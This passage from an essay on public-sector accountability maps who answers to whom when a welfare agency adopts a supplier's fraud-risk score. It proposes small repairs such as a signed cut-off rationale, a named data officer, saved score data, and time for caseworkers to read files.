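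Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, in some cases by becoming more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people altering large amounts of information to meet performance targets and changing it back after the audit. Almost half (47) said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one complained of an "Orwellian feeling".

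The survey cannot show how common these problems are, because the respondents came from an online recruitment site and described their own workplaces. It also did not measure whether records made anyone easier to hold to account. But the reports of evasion are believable, and the agency could easily cause the same behaviour. If the manager ranks caseworkers by how quickly they complete their notes, the caseworkers will soon paste the same sentence into every file. Committees can become a formality too. *LAAF* points out that a committee may meet with no record that it ever changed a decision to put a system into use.

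These are reasons to keep fewer and better records. Software can save the data behind a score without taking the caseworker's time. Chappidi and colleagues suggest rules that limit the use of such records to monitor employees. The agency should not let software write the caseworker's reasons for her. Such a text could explain the score but not why she relied on it, and it could draw blame away from the designers, a risk that Lima and colleagues describe.

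Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, rather than how many forms were completed, which will not show whether review is only a ritual. If caseworkers close none of 650 flagged claims in a month, even though three in four are honest, they are probably not reviewing the claims.

### The agency's map before the score

Before the agency bought the score, its map was short. Each act has one row, which names only the forum most likely to ask about it, so that the map stays readable.

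| Act | Who answers | To whom | For what | Standard | Record | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling staff which claims to examine | Director | Minister | Why these claims and not others | The law and the minister's policy | Written instructions | The minister changes the policy or replaces her |
| Opening an investigation | Caseworker | Manager | Why she picked this claim | The instructions | Her note in the file | The manager closes the investigation or disciplines her |
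| Suspending payments | The agency | Tribunal | Whether the law allowed it in this case | The law | The file and the decision letter | The tribunal annuls the suspension and orders payment |
| Answering a complaint | Complaints officer | Ombudsman | Whether he looked at the evidence afresh | Fair procedure | The file and his reply | The ombudsman publishes criticism and recommends redress |

All four rows pass if the caseworker has time to read the file and writes an honest note. The old process could still be unfair, because a prejudiced caseworker could pick claimants by surname and her manager might never notice. But if he did ask about a choice, he would be asking the person who made it, and he could reverse it.

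### The agency's map after the score

Now suppose the agency uses the score as it did in the claimant's case. The caseworker has four minutes per file, the supplier keeps its method secret, and each software update overwrites the old scores and wage data.

| Act | Who answers | To whom | For what | Standard | Record | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the score | Director | Minister | Why the agency needs it | The law and value for money | Business case | The minister cancels the project or replaces her |
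| Defining fraud for the software: **fails** | Supplier's product manager | The agency, as customer | Why honest overpayments count as fraud | None in the contract | Design papers, which the supplier keeps secret | None until the contract ends |
| Recording wages | Tax authority | Data protection authority | Why it entered one month twice | Accuracy | Its payroll records | An order to correct them, and in some countries a fine |
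| Checking imported wages: **fails** | Nobody | Nobody | Why the duplicate got through | None | None | None |
| Setting the cut-off: **fails** | Unknown | Nobody | Why 70 and not 80 | None | A number in a settings file | None |
| Opening an investigation: **fails** | Caseworker | Manager | What she found in the file | The instructions | Her click, with her name and the time | The manager disciplines her |
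| Suspending payments: **fails** | The agency | Tribunal | Whether the law allowed it in this case | The law | The decision letter, without the data behind the score | The tribunal annuls the suspension and orders payment |
| Answering a complaint: **fails** | Complaints officer | Ombudsman | Whether he looked at the evidence afresh | Fair procedure | A letter confirming that the score was above 70 | The ombudsman publishes criticism and recommends redress |
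| Finding other people with the same error: **fails** | Nobody | Nobody | Whether other claims contain duplicate wages | None | None | None |

The largest change is at the top of the old map, where the director used to answer to the minister for telling staff which claims to examine. The software's definition of fraud and its cut-off now mostly determine which claims those are. The director still answers for buying the score, but the minister could approve of the purchase without hearing about the definition or the cut-off.

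The caseworker's row has changed least on paper. She still answers to the same manager under the same instructions, so a RACI chart would show no difference. But she no longer has time to read the file, and she now clicks where she used to write a note. The row fails the control test. It also fails the consequence test, because she can be disciplined for errors that other people had more power to prevent.

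### The smallest repairs

Six changes repair the seven failing rows.

| Failing row | What is wrong | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Defining fraud for the software | The agency cannot see the record | The supplier describes its definition on one page. The director signs it if she accepts it, and answers to the minister for that choice |
| Setting the cut-off | There is no known actor, forum or useful record | The director signs a comparison of 70 and 80 with her reasons, sends it to the minister and the ombudsman, and repeats this every year |
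| Checking imported wages, and finding other people with the same error | Nobody has either task | A named data officer checks for duplicates before the software scores a claim, searches past claims after each error and reports the results to the director, who can order corrections |
| Opening an investigation | The caseworker lacks time but takes the blame | The agency drops the four-minute limit. She writes a short reason for each decision and may return files she has no time to review, and payments continue until somebody has read them |
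| Suspending payments | The tribunal cannot see the data behind the score | The software saves the wage data, score and version number in the claimant's file until the time for appeals has passed |
| Answering a complaint | The officer can neither check the score nor correct the result | He gets access to the saved data and authority to restart payments |

None of these repairs requires a more accurate or more transparent model. Saving the data is probably the cheapest, and it helps the tribunal, the complaints officer and the ombudsman.

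Letting the caseworker return files means that some fraud could be missed. If she starts with the highest scores, the 200 files she has no time for each month will contain about 34 frauds, assuming that fraud is equally common across scores from 70 to 79. The agency could hire a second caseworker to review those files or accept that some fraud will go uninvestigated. The director has to make that choice and should explain it on her signed page about the cut-off.

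Of the new records, the caseworker's written reason is the most likely to become a formality. Her manager can guard against this by asking her about a few files each month. He should include both claims she closed and claims she investigated. If he asks only about closed claims, she will learn that she can avoid questions by investigating.

With these changes, the data officer would probably have caught the claimant's duplicate wages before the software scored her claim. If not, the caseworker would have had 20 minutes to compare the wage record with the employer's letter. If the caseworker had also missed the duplication, the complaints officer could have restarted the payments while he checked.

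The agency can fix the row on the definition of fraud only if the supplier describes the definition it uses, and the supplier may refuse. If it does, the director cannot honestly sign that she accepts the definition, so the row still fails. She would then have to explain to the minister why the agency keeps paying for a score without knowing what it measures.
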